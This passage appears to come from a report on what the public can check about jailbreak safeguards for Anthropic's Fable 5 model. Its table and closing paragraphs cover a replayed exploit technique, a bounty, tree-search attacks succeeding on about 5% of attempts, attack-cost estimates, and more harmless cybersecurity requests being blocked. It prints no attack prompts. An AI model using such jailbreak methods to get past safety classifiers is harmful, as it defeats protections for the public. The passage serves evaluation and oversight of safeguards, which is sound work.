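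### What the public can check about Fable 5

The table compares Anthropic's June and August 2026 announcements with the quantities a reader needs to judge what remains exploitable in Fable 5. Anthropic refers readers to a system card and a risk report for its fuller evaluations.

| Quantity | What Anthropic's announcements give | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for success | Categories of blocked requests and draft criteria for severity | Anyone can read them, but few people have seen Amazon's report |
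| Help beyond weaker models | None, since all eight other models tested could produce the same exploit demonstration | Only people with Amazon's report can repeat the comparison |
| Reported technique, replayed | Over 99% blocked, with no number of attempts | Nobody without the technique. US government researchers tested the safeguards, but Anthropic gives only their overall verdict |
| Variants of that technique | No figure | Nobody without the technique |
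| Attacks that adapt | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bounty before launch | Outsiders can run their own. Franco's tree search succeeded on about 5% of attempts against the model |
| Cost of a working attack | No figure | Anyone who pays for access can search. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 combinations and estimated a minimum cost of about $14,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | Cybersecurity: more than before, with no figure. Biology: about 85% fewer diverted | Users get a notice when Fable 5 blocks a request, so they can count on their own prompts |
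| Harmful biology requests missed | No figure | Testers would need expert-written requests and permission to send them |
| Products with the fix | Where the model returned on 1 July and where it would return later | Customers can send the same requests through each product |
| Time to fix | Dates from which anyone can calculate it | Press reports confirm the main dates |
| Reports, repeat findings and detected misuse | No counts. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak | Nobody |
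| Expected harm | No figure | Nobody, though outsiders could build their own estimate |

The pre-launch bounty is weaker evidence than it seems from its 1,000 hours, because Anthropic also reported at launch that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing. Hours also aren't independent attempts, so they can't be used as n in the 3/n formula.

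Outsiders have been able to supply the most useful figures on attack success and cost because anyone can buy access to the model. They can't check the figure of over 99% for the fix itself without the technique, which Anthropic has good reason to keep confidential while it may work on other models. But Anthropic could publish the number of attempts, how many got through and how much the wording varied without revealing much to an attacker.
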